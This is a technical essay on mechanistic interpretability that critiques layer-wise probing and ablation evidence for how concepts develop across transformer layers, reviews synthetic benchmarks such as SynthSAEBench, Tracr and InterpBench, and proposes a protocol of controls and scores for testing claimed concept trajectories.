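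Another retraction concerns model design. Henry told general readers in *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)* that a newer way of choosing the layer for a probe worked better in models with standard multi-head attention (78.3% of trials) than in those with grouped-query attention (47.1%), which saves memory by sharing parts of the computation. In new measurements covering more models, the newer method did better in 13 of 17 multi-head models and 6 of 9 grouped-query models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

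### Removing the direction that defines the score

Henry's causal evidence comes from ablation. He takes the direction from one group's average to the other's at some layer, removes it from every activation there, and measures how far separation falls. If $d$ is the difference between the averages and $u=d/\lVert d\rVert$, the removal changes each activation $h$ to $h-(h\cdot u)\,u$. The new difference between the averages is

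$$d-(d\cdot u)\,u=d-\lVert d\rVert\,u=0$$

Separation at that layer is now exactly zero, whatever the texts were about. Shuffling the labels, calculating a new direction from the meaningless groups and removing it would also reduce the separation between those groups to zero. The test is circular because it removes the quantity it then measures.

Henry acknowledges this and points out that only the effect on the final layer is informative, since later layers might restore the difference. But part of that effect is also automatic, because the residual stream carries content forward from earlier layers. Suppose the averages differ by 4 units at layer 10, and later layers add a perpendicular difference of 3 units whatever happens at layer 10. The final difference is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$. Removing the layer 10 difference reduces it to 3, a fall of 40%, even though no later layer used the removed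 direction. The same problem affected the removal of predecessors in Gemma 2.

Comparing layers helps less than it seems to. In the validation study, removing the direction cut separation by at least 20 percentage points in 98% of cases at the peaks of low-scoring zones, and in 28% of cases at layers far from a peak. But Henry chose the peaks for high separation and the distant layers for low separation, so there was more to remove at the peaks. The size of the contrast also depends on the cut-off. Peaks meet a cut-off of 5 points about 1.7 times as often as distant layers, and a cut-off of 50 points about 20 times as often.

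In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removing a concept's direction reduced final separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. The damage therefore depends on which direction is removed. However, a random direction is a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it has almost no overlap with any particular direction. Henry noticed that the ratio between the two effects mostly tracks the model's width, and withdrew his earlier reading of it as a measure of how precisely a model encodes concepts.

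A test of the model's behaviour avoids the circularity because it measures next-word predictions rather than $S$. In a small pilot by Henry, removing the concept's direction had a specific effect on predictions in 27 of 28 models, so the directions do matter to the output. But removing it at the peak suppressed the concept no more than removing it at a matched control layer. This is evidence against treating the peak as the layer where the concept has the most effect on predictions, although the pilot changed one layer at a time and could have missed a modest difference.

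### Pairs that measured something else

The reliability of a concept's curve depends on the quality of the texts used to produce it. In an audit of the 17-concept data, 31 people rated 180 pairs, and 119 (66%) passed as clean examples of the intended contrast. Fourteen of the concepts did reasonably well, with at least 76% of ratings valid.

Moral valence was the worst, with no clean pairs out of ten. The second text in each pair was supposed to be morally neutral but was morally bad, so the pairs contrasted good with bad instead of moral content with its absence. A text about a cruel act also has moral content, so a model could detect that content well and still treat the two texts alike in that respect. Causation and deception had a milder form of the problem.

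Someone has to read the texts to find a problem like this, because no automatic check on the activations would have found it. A probe can separate good from bad as easily as moral from neutral, and the resulting direction is stable and has causal effects. The control tasks from the BERT debate would not help either, since they don't test what the labels mean.

The second error was that about 72% of the exfiltration pairs had their two texts swapped. This reverses the difference between the averages and shrinks it to 44% (72% − 28%) of its correct length. Because $S$ ignores the sign, the concept would have looked weaker on the curve, but the mistake would not have been visible. Henry corrected the labels and reran the analysis.

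*Geometric Evolution Maps* also checks whether 250 pairs are enough to estimate a direction. It splits the pairs in half, calculates a direction from each half and compares the two. Their cosine similarity was about 0.97 in seven models but 0.76 in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the direction from GPT-2 lowered a probe's performance on new texts from 0.995 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance), but removing it from Gemma 2 2B left the probe's performance unchanged. The concept was plainly present in both models, so removal failed in Gemma because the direction was badly estimated. Henry estimates that Gemma would need about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2. The split-half check takes almost no extra compute and would be useful in any study that follows directions through the layers.

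### The handoff layer and a control for depth

Researchers often take a concept's direction from the layer where separation peaks. *Geometric Evolution Maps* proposes taking it from a later layer, where the direction has stopped rotating, which Henry calls the handoff layer. Version 1 described a detector that found this layer by checking when rotation fell below a threshold. Version 2 reports that the code never contained such a detector. The handoff layer is the first layer after a zone ends, or the final layer if the zone reaches the end of the network.

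This definition produced some high cosines automatically. Version 1 reported a median cosine of 1.000 between the directions at the handoff layer and the final layer, as evidence that the direction had settled. Version 2 compares the direction at the end of each zone with the one at its handoff layer. In 45.2% of cases these are the same layer, so the cosine is exactly 1. Without those cases, the average is 0.828.

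The main test covered 29 models and 17 concepts, or 493 trials. In each trial, Henry removed the concept's direction at the handoff layer of every zone, and separately at the peak of every zone, then measured separation at the final layer. Removing the direction at the handoff layers reduced separation more than removing it at the peaks in 69.2% of trials.

But the handoff layer comes after the peak, and removing a concept later leaves the model fewer layers in which to restore it. A fair control has to remove directions at the same depth without using the handoff rule. Henry's first attempt seemed to settle the question in favour of the handoff layer, but his second reversed that conclusion.

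| Handoff layers compared with | Handoff better | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| The peak of each zone | 341 of 493 (69.2%) | Handoff layers are deeper |
| One layer, matched in depth to the earliest handoff layer | 361 of 382 (94.5%) | Handoff removal uses more layers, most of them deeper |
| One depth-matched layer for each handoff layer | 263 of 493 (53.3%) | Some control layers lie inside a zone |

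In the second row, Henry removed directions at an average of 2.57 handoff layers but at only one control layer. The control was meant to hold depth constant but did not, because the control layer was on average 36% of the way through the network, while the deepest handoff layer was at 96%. When he used one control layer for each handoff layer, the advantage almost disappeared. Across models, the 53.3% result is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.456).

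The handoff layers may still have a small advantage. When four models with known measurement problems are excluded, the handoff layers win 61.2% of trials (p = 0.037). Henry tried four reasonable sets of models and two ways of combining the results, and only this one of the eight combinations gave a p-value below 0.05. He declined to claim an effect from it, which seems right. The matched control is also imperfect, because the last zone always ends at the final layer and so has no later layer to compare with. In 453 of the 493 trials, at least one control layer had to come from inside a zone.

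Taking a direction from after the peak probably still works better than taking it from the peak, at least for this measure. But the evidence no longer supports the explanation that the model has finished assembling the concept by that point.

### What held up

Henry made these mistakes unusually easy to find. He posted seven predictions on his website on 5 April 2026, before running the full analysis, and later reported that the framework paper had confirmed none of them. He released the code, the text pairs and activations from 46 models, and listed what he changed between versions and why. He had also said that regular failure in a model whose directions rotate a lot would count against the handoff method. This happened with the smallest Pythia model, and he conceded that it counted against the method.

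These practices have limits. No outside registry recorded the date of the predictions, and Henry had already seen some curves with several peaks when he designed the detector, so the method and the test were not fully separate. The same person did both the original analysis and the recomputation, though someone else could now repeat them from the released data.

The finding that a concept's direction changes with depth is better supported. The average cosine between the directions at the start and end of a zone is 0.285, far below the 0.97 between two estimates at the same layer. This comparison slightly overstates the change, because Henry measured the 0.97 at the peaks, where estimates are best. The result supports the warning that a rule based on matching directions can lose track of a concept that is still present.

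Rotation alone doesn't show that the model is assembling anything, though. If layers only made random additions, as in the MindCraft example, the directions after one layer and after twelve would have a cosine of $\sqrt{1/12}$, or 0.29. The cosine between layers 12 and 24 would be 0.71, so random additions alone would be unlikely to produce an average of 0.285 across the early and late zones, but they could still account for a good part of the rotation.

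The finding that separation curves can have more than one peak also still holds. Concepts have 2.20 zones on average, although this count depends on the settings for accepting and merging peaks. Henry has not checked those settings on a network where the true number of stages is known.

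## Networks whose correct answer is known in advance

Biologists can test a method on cells simulated with dyngen, where the user designs the trajectory the cells follow. Interpretability researchers have two partial substitutes. They can generate artificial activations from features they choose, to test whether an SAE finds those features at a single layer. They can also build a whole network that runs a known program, to test whether a method recovers the order in which the program's variables are computed and which earlier variables each one depends on.

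### Planting features in one layer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations from 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions. Each feature has a direction $d_i$ of length 1. An activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by a strength $c_i$, plus a constant $b$:

$$a=\sum_i c_i d_i+b$$

The generator draws one random number per feature from a bell curve and activates the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds differ, so some features are active in up to 40% of samples and others in as few as 0.05%. The random numbers can be correlated, which makes some features tend to appear together. On average, 34 features are active at once. Each active feature gets a strength, usually between 4 and 5.

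There are 21 times as many features as dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. On average, a feature's direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, so reading one feature always picks up a little of the others.

Two thirds of the features also belong to trees. A child feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only when its parent, "dog", is active, and siblings never fire together. The parent and child exist at the same layer and neither came first, so the tree does not describe how a concept develops across layers.

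An SAE can make a concept appear to change between layers when it hasn't. When a specific feature never fires without a general one, an SAE may learn "animal except dog" and "dog" instead of "animal" and "dog", a failure called absorption. If this happens at layer 11 but not at layer 10, a matching rule could classify "animal" as having changed or branched between the two layers.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 features each and treated every SAE feature as a detector for the planted feature it resembled most. The best kind had an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of what the SAEs missed was available in the activations. The SAEs that reconstructed the activations best were poor detectors, and increasing the crowding improved their reconstruction but made their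 detection worse.

The 0.88 makes the SAEs look more complete than they are, because it averages over SAE features and ignores the planted features that no SAE feature detects. With 4,096 SAE features, at most a quarter of the planted features can have their own SAE feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because a real network probably has more features than any SAE trained on it. But if the SAEs at two neighbouring layers detect somewhat different sets of planted features, a matching rule will report births and deaths even though the features themselves haven't changed.

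### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 uncorrelated features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each sparse autoencoder (SAE) exactly 3,200 features and the correct target for the number active at once. They then compared each planted feature with the closest SAE feature, using a cosine similarity of 0.8 as the threshold for a good match.

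| Planted firing rates | Variance explained | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | About 0.67 for the other three kinds | 99.9% | Almost none |
| Very unequal | About 0.71 | 43% | 7–9% |

When all the features fired equally often, a BatchTopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining two thirds of the variance. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for every sample, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit makes TopK less likely to find a wrong solution.

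With unequal rates, which are more realistic, all four kinds recovered mainly the most common features. This matters for depth trajectories because a feature's firing rate can change between layers. If a concept becomes more specific with depth, and therefore rarer, the SAEs at later layers could fail to recover it even though the network still represents it.

The same study trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B but forced every direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The restricted BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.88 on an automatic interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did at least as well on a causal editing test. The researchers added the restriction because they had noticed that directions in ordinary SAEs also stay close to where they start.

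SAE features that stay close to their random starting directions can produce false matches between layers. Suppose a researcher trains SAEs at layers 10 and 11 from the same starting directions, and each feature ends at a cosine of 0.8 with its start. If the features move away from their starts in unrelated ways, two that began at the same direction will still have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. They could look like one persistent feature even though the SAEs learned nothing in common. Using a different random seed at each layer avoids this.

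Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, used a smaller problem with stricter definitions. He planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and trained 200 SAEs of the oldest common kind, which penalises total activation. None of them achieved full recovery, which required every planted feature to have its own SAE feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

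Recovering all 256 features is a strict requirement. If each feature had an independent 99% chance of recovery, only about 8% of runs would pass. But even in the best of the ten settings, an average of only 3.6% of the planted features had a match. The typical feature's best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73 depending on the setting, compared with about 0.34 for 256 random directions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout. Training one setting for twice as long didn't help, and neither did using the usual training method in a further 3,300 runs, though a third of those had too few features to succeed.

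Plascencia found no merging of parent and child features, although theory for a simpler case had suggested that SAEs would merge them. He did find false splits. In the one setting with 512 SAE features, 5 of the 20 runs had two SAE features that matched the same planted feature. The planted feature had not divided, so anyone comparing one of these SAEs with an SAE from an earlier layer could wrongly report a branch. The study covers only one kind of SAE, which later designs were meant to improve on, so it is weak evidence about the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope.

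### When an SAE finds the planted features

Recovery was better for common features, for the kind of SAE with the strictest limit on active features, and for larger dictionaries. In Plascencia's comparison, doubling the dictionary raised the matched share from 0.1% to 3.6%. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a mathematical condition that accounts for part of this. Number the true features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. An SAE with $m$ features recovers feature $i$ if

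$$p_i\ge C\,T(m),\qquad T(m)=\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

$T(m)$ is the sum of the frequencies of all features beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$ and $C=1$, an SAE with 100 features is guaranteed to recover the 10 most common, and one with 10,000 features the 100 most common. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered far more than this minimum.

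The theorem applies only if the SAE's error is close to the lowest possible and it uses the right number of active features per input. It also assumes that no feature always appears with another, although a second theorem covers simple hierarchies. In the sanity-check study, the SAEs had room for every planted feature, so $T(m)$ was zero, but most of them still failed, which shows that training can miss a good dictionary even when one exists.

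Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also show how a change in dictionary size can look like development. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on text embeddings from two models. In the Gemini embeddings, the SAE with 512 features had a general feature for words beginning with "a" that fired on 96% of "ab" words and 99% of "as" words. With 2,048 features, the general feature fired on only 24% of "ab" words and 39% of "as" words, and a separate feature fired on 87% of "ab" words. In much larger SAEs, the general feature was a good detector again.

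The embeddings were the same every time, so nothing had branched. The dip also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more active features, so the limit on active features seems to be the main cause. The Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 has far fewer active features than those for layers 2 and 4. This difference could also produce some of the apparent splits at layer 3, followed by apparent mergers at layer 4.

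### Compiling a program into a transformer

Features planted at a single layer don't develop across layers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) creates features that do, by starting from a program and calculating the weights of a transformer that runs it. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on one position at a time becomes an MLP, and an operation that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. The compiler works out which variables depend on which, assigns each operation to a layer, and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

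One example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first creates a variable, `is_x`, which is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. It then averages `is_x` over the current and earlier positions to get `frac_prevs`. For the input "x a c x", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 and `frac_prevs` is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network has two layers, each with an attention step followed by an MLP.

| Variable | Where the network writes it | What it comes from | What happens next |
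|---|---|---|---|
| Token and position | Input | The text | Both stay unchanged |
| `is_x` | MLP of layer 1 | Token | Attention in layer 2 reads it, and it stays unchanged |
| `frac_prevs` | Attention of layer 2 | `is_x` at the current and earlier positions | The network outputs it |

The attention step in layer 1 and the MLP in layer 2 do nothing. This table is a true depth trajectory, in which we know the layer where each concept first appears and all the earlier concepts it is built from.

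A probe's result can still differ from the table. The token's identity is in the residual stream from the start, so a probe for "this token is x" succeeds before layer 1 has written `is_x`. The probe detects that the information is present, while the table lists when the network writes the variable that it later uses. Ablation after layer 1 shows which one the network uses, because removing the dimension for the token "x" leaves the answer intact, but removing `is_x` destroys it.

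A probe for `frac_prevs` would also do better than chance at layer 1, before the network has used information from any other token, because the current token is part of the average. If the tokens are random and independent, `is_x` explains $1/i$ of the variance in `frac_prevs` at position $i$, or a quarter at the fourth token.

Sometimes even the program does not determine a concept's birth layer. Another example network sorts numbers, which requires counting the tokens smaller than the current one. If the count is $w$, an attention step first writes $1/(1+w)$, and the next MLP converts this to $w$. With three smaller tokens, the residual stream contains 1/4 after attention and 3 after the MLP. The count first appears at the attention step if the information only has to be present, but at the MLP if it has to be in its final form.

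A network's behaviour alone cannot show how concepts develop across its layers. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs into networks that detect the letters "ab" in different ways. The networks give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters. A method that produces the same trajectory for both networks must be wrong about at least one of them.

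Tracr reserves a variable's dimensions in every layer, so no variable rotates or fades once the network has written it. This makes compiled networks a useful negative control for claims about rotation and death, but they can't show whether a method would detect a real rotation or death.

### Making the known networks more realistic

Compiled networks are also unusually easy to interpret. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to turn compiled weights back into programs. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs did the same thing as the originals. A method that succeeds on Tracr networks may be relying on how easy they are to interpret.

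Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The network for `frac_prevs` went from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy. The compressed sorting network also gave nearly perfect answers, but it encoded each token's target position differently from the original. As a result, its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original outputs, and the program no longer described exactly what the network did.

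Compression doesn't reliably produce superposition either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that compressed Tracr networks never represented more features than they had dimensions, and instead lost features and then stopped working when the dimensions ran out. Superposition works when most features are inactive on most inputs, but a small program uses most of its variables on every input.

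Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train ordinary-looking networks to follow a known program. For example, if `frac_prevs` runs on "x a c x" but the values of `is_x` are replaced with those from "a a c a", which are all zero, the program outputs only zeros. The researchers make the same swap in the network component they have assigned to `is_x`, and train the network until it also outputs zeros.

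That alone doesn't stop other components from contributing to the answer, so the researchers also swap the activations of components that have no role in the program and penalise any change in the output. They call this strict interchange intervention training. Of the 86 networks in the collection, 85 are based on compiled programs and one is based on a simplified account of how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

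Each layer of a compiled program corresponds to the same layer of the trained network, so the birth layers remain known. The directions that represent the variables are no longer known, because training fixes which component carries a variable but not how the component encodes it. The network also may not match the program perfectly. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activations of components outside the program with averages had no effect, but setting some of them to zero did. This evidence is ambiguous, because zeros can push a network into states it never normally enters.

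On this benchmark, ACDC, which finds the important connections in a network by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand found no clear difference between the two methods. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because each network in the benchmark performs one small task and has too few features for superposition.

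More recent studies extend this approach. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes collections of 121 and 86 RASP programs, which provide enough examples to estimate error rates. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a compiled algorithm into an existing language model, which places a known mechanism among many unknown ones. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), current language models choose a strategy for a game and write it directly into a network's weights. One of these networks uses 815 of its 20,486 weights, so its weights are no more densely used than a compiled network's.

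The five-layer model in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) is the closest thing to a realistic language model with known parts. It was trained on short children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's MLP allowed to be active at any token. Each MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors. At layer 2, an SAE's features had an average best cosine of 0.465 with those vectors. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709, still far from full recovery. Researchers know what each MLP in this model can add to the stream, but not which neuron at layer 3 continues the work of which neuron at layer 2.

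### A generator with several layers

So the artificial activations have crowding but no depth, and the compiled networks have depth but no crowding. Compiled networks also lack redundancy, meaning several components that can do the same job. The generator described here is a new proposal for combining these properties. It would plant thousands of features and keep a hidden record of each one's birth layer, ancestors, changes and end. The vector at layer $l$ would be

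$$x_l=\sum_{i\in A_l}c_{i,l}\,d_{i,l}+n_l$$

where $A_l$ is the set of features that exist at that layer and $n_l$ is noise. A feature's strength $c_{i,l}$ and direction $d_{i,l}$ can both change with depth. The layer's own contribution is the difference $x_{l+1}-x_l$, so the data have the same additive form as a residual stream.

| Planted event | What changes between two layers | Mistake it can expose |
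|---|---|---|
| Birth | A new feature fires when two existing ones are active together | Wrong birth layer or ancestor |
| Persistence | The feature stays the same while the rest of the stream grows | False death |
| Rotation | The feature fires on the same inputs in a new direction | False death and false birth |
| Split | One feature ends and two new ones divide its inputs | Missed branch |
| Merge | Two features end and a new one fires whenever either would have | Missing ancestor |
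| Death | The layer subtracts the feature from the stream | False persistence |

Rotation needs a precise rule, because its size determines how hard the test is. If a direction turns by an angle $\varphi$ at each layer, then

$$d_{i,l+1}=\cos\varphi\;d_{i,l}+\sin\varphi\;u$$

where $u$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $d_{i,l}$. With $\varphi=20°$, neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.94. If $u$ is perpendicular to all the feature's earlier directions each time, the cosine after five layers is $0.94^5\approx0.73$. If the direction keeps turning in one plane, it is $\cos100°\approx-0.17$. A chain of matches between neighbouring layers could follow the feature in both cases, whereas a direct match over five layers would fail in the second.

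The generator should also include events that only look like branching. Two features could exist from the start with nearly the same direction and then move apart. Or a second feature could arrive from another token while the first stays in place, as may happen at "fail" in "You never fail."

A table of generated activations is enough to test SAEs and matching rules, but not ablation, because removing a feature from the saved activations for layer 5 doesn't change those for layer 6. To test ablation, each layer must calculate its changes from the vector it receives, and crowding makes this difficult.

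With the settings of SynthSAEBench, activation vectors have an average length of 28 in 768 dimensions, so when a layer reads a feature along a single direction, the other features add noise with a standard deviation of about $28/\sqrt{768}\approx1$. Suppose the feature has a strength of 4.5 and the layer treats it as active when the reading exceeds 2.25. Noise alone would push the reading above that threshold about 1.3% of the time. If the feature is active in 0.5% of samples, roughly 70% of the detections would be false, and later layers would build on those errors. Probes on SynthSAEBench do much better because they learn to cancel the interference, so the layers would also have to learn how to read the feature.

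The strict training behind InterpBench is a natural way to do this, but it would have to control individual directions, and it currently controls only whole attention heads and MLPs. Gupta and colleagues suggest this extension, along with putting many circuits into one network. To include redundancy, the network would also need a backup component that writes a feature only if the main one has failed to, so that ablation alone would miss the feature's real source.

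Several of these parts already exist. SynthSAEBench provides the firing rates, crowding and hierarchy, Tracr provides variables with known layers and ancestors, and InterpBench provides the training method. The proposal adds the record of which concepts descend from which across layers, the planted rotations, splits, merges and deaths, the misleading cases, and the backups. The version that only generates activations should be fairly easy to build, but it is not yet known whether training can make a crowded network follow such a record exactly.

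### Would success on artificial networks transfer?

A method that works on artificial networks may fail on real ones. Lindner and colleagues say researchers should treat tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar", and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of phenomena in real networks that nobody has thought to simulate. Like dyngen, the proposed generator would favour methods that share its assumptions. It assumes that concepts are separate directions with definite beginnings and ends. If real concepts form gradually or lie along curved surfaces, a high score would be weak evidence that a method works on real networks.

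There is some evidence that results from simulated data transfer to real language models. Matryoshka SAEs find planted features best in SynthSAEBench, and they also do well on tests with real language models despite their poor reconstruction. But in the sanity-check study, they were among the three kinds of SAE that recovered very few features. The two studies differ in dictionary size, hierarchy and scoring, so even the ranking of methods depends on the details of the simulation.

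Gupta and colleagues argue that failure is still informative, as with dyngen, because a method that can't find the right circuit in a tiny network won't give faithful results in a large one. This holds only if the artificial network is easier in every way that matters to the method, and InterpBench's networks may not be. Two of the weaker methods tested on them rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small internal changes. The researchers found that these gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to 100% accuracy. Those two methods may therefore have failed because of how the researchers made the networks.

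Changing one property at a time would help tell these cases apart. A matching rule might, for example, start to lose features when they rotate by more than 30° per layer. A researcher could then estimate how fast directions rotate in Gemma 2 by training probes for known concepts at neighbouring layers. Rotation well above 30° per layer would be a good reason to distrust the rule on Gemma 2. If rotation is much slower, that failure matters less, and the researcher can move on to crowding or redundancy.

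## A protocol for testing a claimed trajectory

The table compares two of the biological tests with the four claims about networks.

| Case | Kind of claim | Method | What served as truth | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saelens and colleagues, cells | Shape of a trajectory, and order along it | 45 trajectory inference tools | Designed trajectories for simulated cells, published ones for real cells | Many data sets with no trajectory |
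| Forrow and Schiebinger, cells | Ancestry | LineageOT | Simulated ancestry and the known lineage of a worm | A worm test with labels that the method had not also received as input |
| Tenney and colleagues, BERT | Order | Probes on mixtures of layers | The order of steps in older software | Examples matched for length, and removal of an earlier stage |
| Laptev and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Identity and ancestry | Most similar direction | Whether removing a predecessor switched the feature off | An unrelated direction with the same overlap |
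| Tian and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Branching | First layer where similarity falls below 0.9 | None | Swaps between synonyms, and other token positions |
| Henry, about 30 models | Birth layer and order | Peaks in a separation curve | Agreement between models | A network with a known number of stages |

Only the biologists scored their methods against known answers. The six-step protocol below is a new proposal for doing the same with networks. Most of its parts come from published research, but none of the studies in the table carried out all six steps.

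### 1. State the claim and what would refute it

A testable claim specifies the model, the texts, the token, the criterion for a concept's presence and the allowed error. For "You never fail.", a researcher might claim that in GPT-2 small, the birth layer of the phrase's positive sentiment at the token "fail" is layer 7, give or take one. They might add that this sentiment depends on information about negation at layer 5. The two parts can fail separately. If a probe can't read the phrase's sentiment until layer 10, the claimed birth layer is wrong. If replacing the negation information at layer 5 affects the sentiment no more than an irrelevant change of the same size, there is no evidence that the sentiment depends on that information.

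This is also the time to check that the experiment is large enough. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) recommends calculating statistical power before running an experiment. For MindCraft's 29 word pairs, that calculation would have shown that a null result would mean little.

### 2. Fix the detector's settings in advance

A detector has many settings, including the threshold, the matching rule, the kind of SAE and the token it reads. Researchers who choose these after seeing the results can usually find a combination that gives a tidy trajectory. In Henry's data, the models seemed to share an order under one reasonable rule for identifying a concept's main peak, but not under another.

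The remedy is to choose settings on one set of data and test on another. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) scanned eight layers using 128 questions from one benchmark, fixed one layer for each of two token positions, and then ran the test on 512 questions from a different benchmark. Li fitted the thresholds of a matching rule on one combination of layer and SAE size, froze them, and excluded that combination from every comparison. Li also marked each analysis added after the scoring, so readers can tell which results were planned.

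### 3. Run the method where there is nothing to find

An untrained network is a useful negative control because it has layers, attention and a residual stream but has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature and scored how well the description identified the tokens that activated it. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random networks. A researcher could therefore find describable features at every layer of an untrained network and draw trajectories through them.

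Trained and random models did differ on one measure, the range of tokens that features responded to. This range widened in later layers of trained models, while features in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The change with depth was better evidence of learning than the quality of the features at any one layer.

A researcher can get an untrained network either by using the model's weights from before training or by replacing each trained weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance. The second method is probably the harder test, because Heap and colleagues found that the networks it produced resembled the trained models more closely.

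This control is limited because some findings in a random network are correct. The network still carries each token's identity forward, so a probe may correctly read "never" at layer 5. Attention also still moves information, so changing a word will still affect the last token. But if the MindCraft method drew much the same tree for a randomised Qwen, the tree would reflect the architecture and not anything Qwen had learned about concepts.

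Two other controls are shuffled labels, for claims about presence and birth layers, and smooth drift, for claims about branching. The shuffling should keep text length and token position the same. To simulate smooth drift, a researcher starts with a set of vectors and adds small random steps at each layer, so that all the vectors change without any branching.

One control of each kind isn't enough to estimate how often a method gives a false positive. If the true rate were 5%, a method would pass 59 independent controls about 5% of the time ($0.95^{59}\approx0.048$). A researcher therefore needs about 59 independent controls without a false positive to argue that the rate is below 5%.

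A method that never finds anything would pass all of these, so the protocol also needs positive controls. Reblitz-Richardson gives an example from the language model OLMo 3 7B, testing whether certain directions lay within a "moral" subspace at the token where the model decides whether to refuse a request. Directions already known to be moral scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions matched to the activations. This showed that the measurement did not work at that token. Without this control, any direction of interest that scored low there would have seemed unrelated to morality.

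Random directions can fail as a baseline too. In Qwen2.5 7B, one dimension accounted for 59% of the variance, so random directions drawn to match the spread of the activations nearly all pointed the same way. Rescaling each dimension by its spread largely fixed this.

### 4. Score it where the answer is known

The next step is to run the frozen method on networks whose answer is known, such as compiled programs, the trained networks in InterpBench and, if someone builds it, the multi-layer generator. Each kind of claim needs its own score, just as the biologists scored topology, branches, cell positions and genes separately.

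| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Presence | Share of false alarms and share of misses |
| Birth layer | Average error in layers |
| Order | Kendall's τ-b |
| Identity | Share of matches that are correct, and share of true matches found |
| Ancestry | F1 for links between concepts |
| Branching | False branches and missed branches, counted separately |

An invented example shows why one combined score would mislead. Suppose a network has eight concepts with known birth layers:

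| Concept | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True birth layer | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Recovered birth layer | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The errors add up to 5 layers, so the average error is 5/8, or 0.63. That is quite good, since guessing layer 6 for every concept would give an average error of 2.25. But concept E accounts for three of the five layers, so the average greatly understates the error for E.

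For order, Kendall's τ needs a correction because some concepts share a layer. The corrected version is

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_1)(N-T_2)}}$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs in the right and wrong order, $N$ is the number of all pairs, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied in the true and recovered lists. Eight concepts make 28 pairs. Two are tied in the true list (B with C, and D with E) and one in the recovered list (E with G). Of the other 25, only E and F are in the wrong order, so

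$$\tau_b=\frac{24-1}{\sqrt{26\times27}}\approx0.87$$

Now suppose the network has seven true ancestry links, and the method reports nine, of which five are correct. The share of reported links that are correct is 5/9, the share of true links found is 5/7, and

$$F_1=\frac{2\times5}{9+7}\approx0.63$$

The method orders the concepts well but gets four of its nine links wrong and misses two real ones. This can happen because one concept can come before another without being its ancestor. Even a perfect order leaves 26 pairs in which one concept comes before the other, and only seven are real links. Picking nine of the 26 at random would give an F1 of about 0.30, so the method's F1 of 0.63 is better than chance but too low to trust any particular link.

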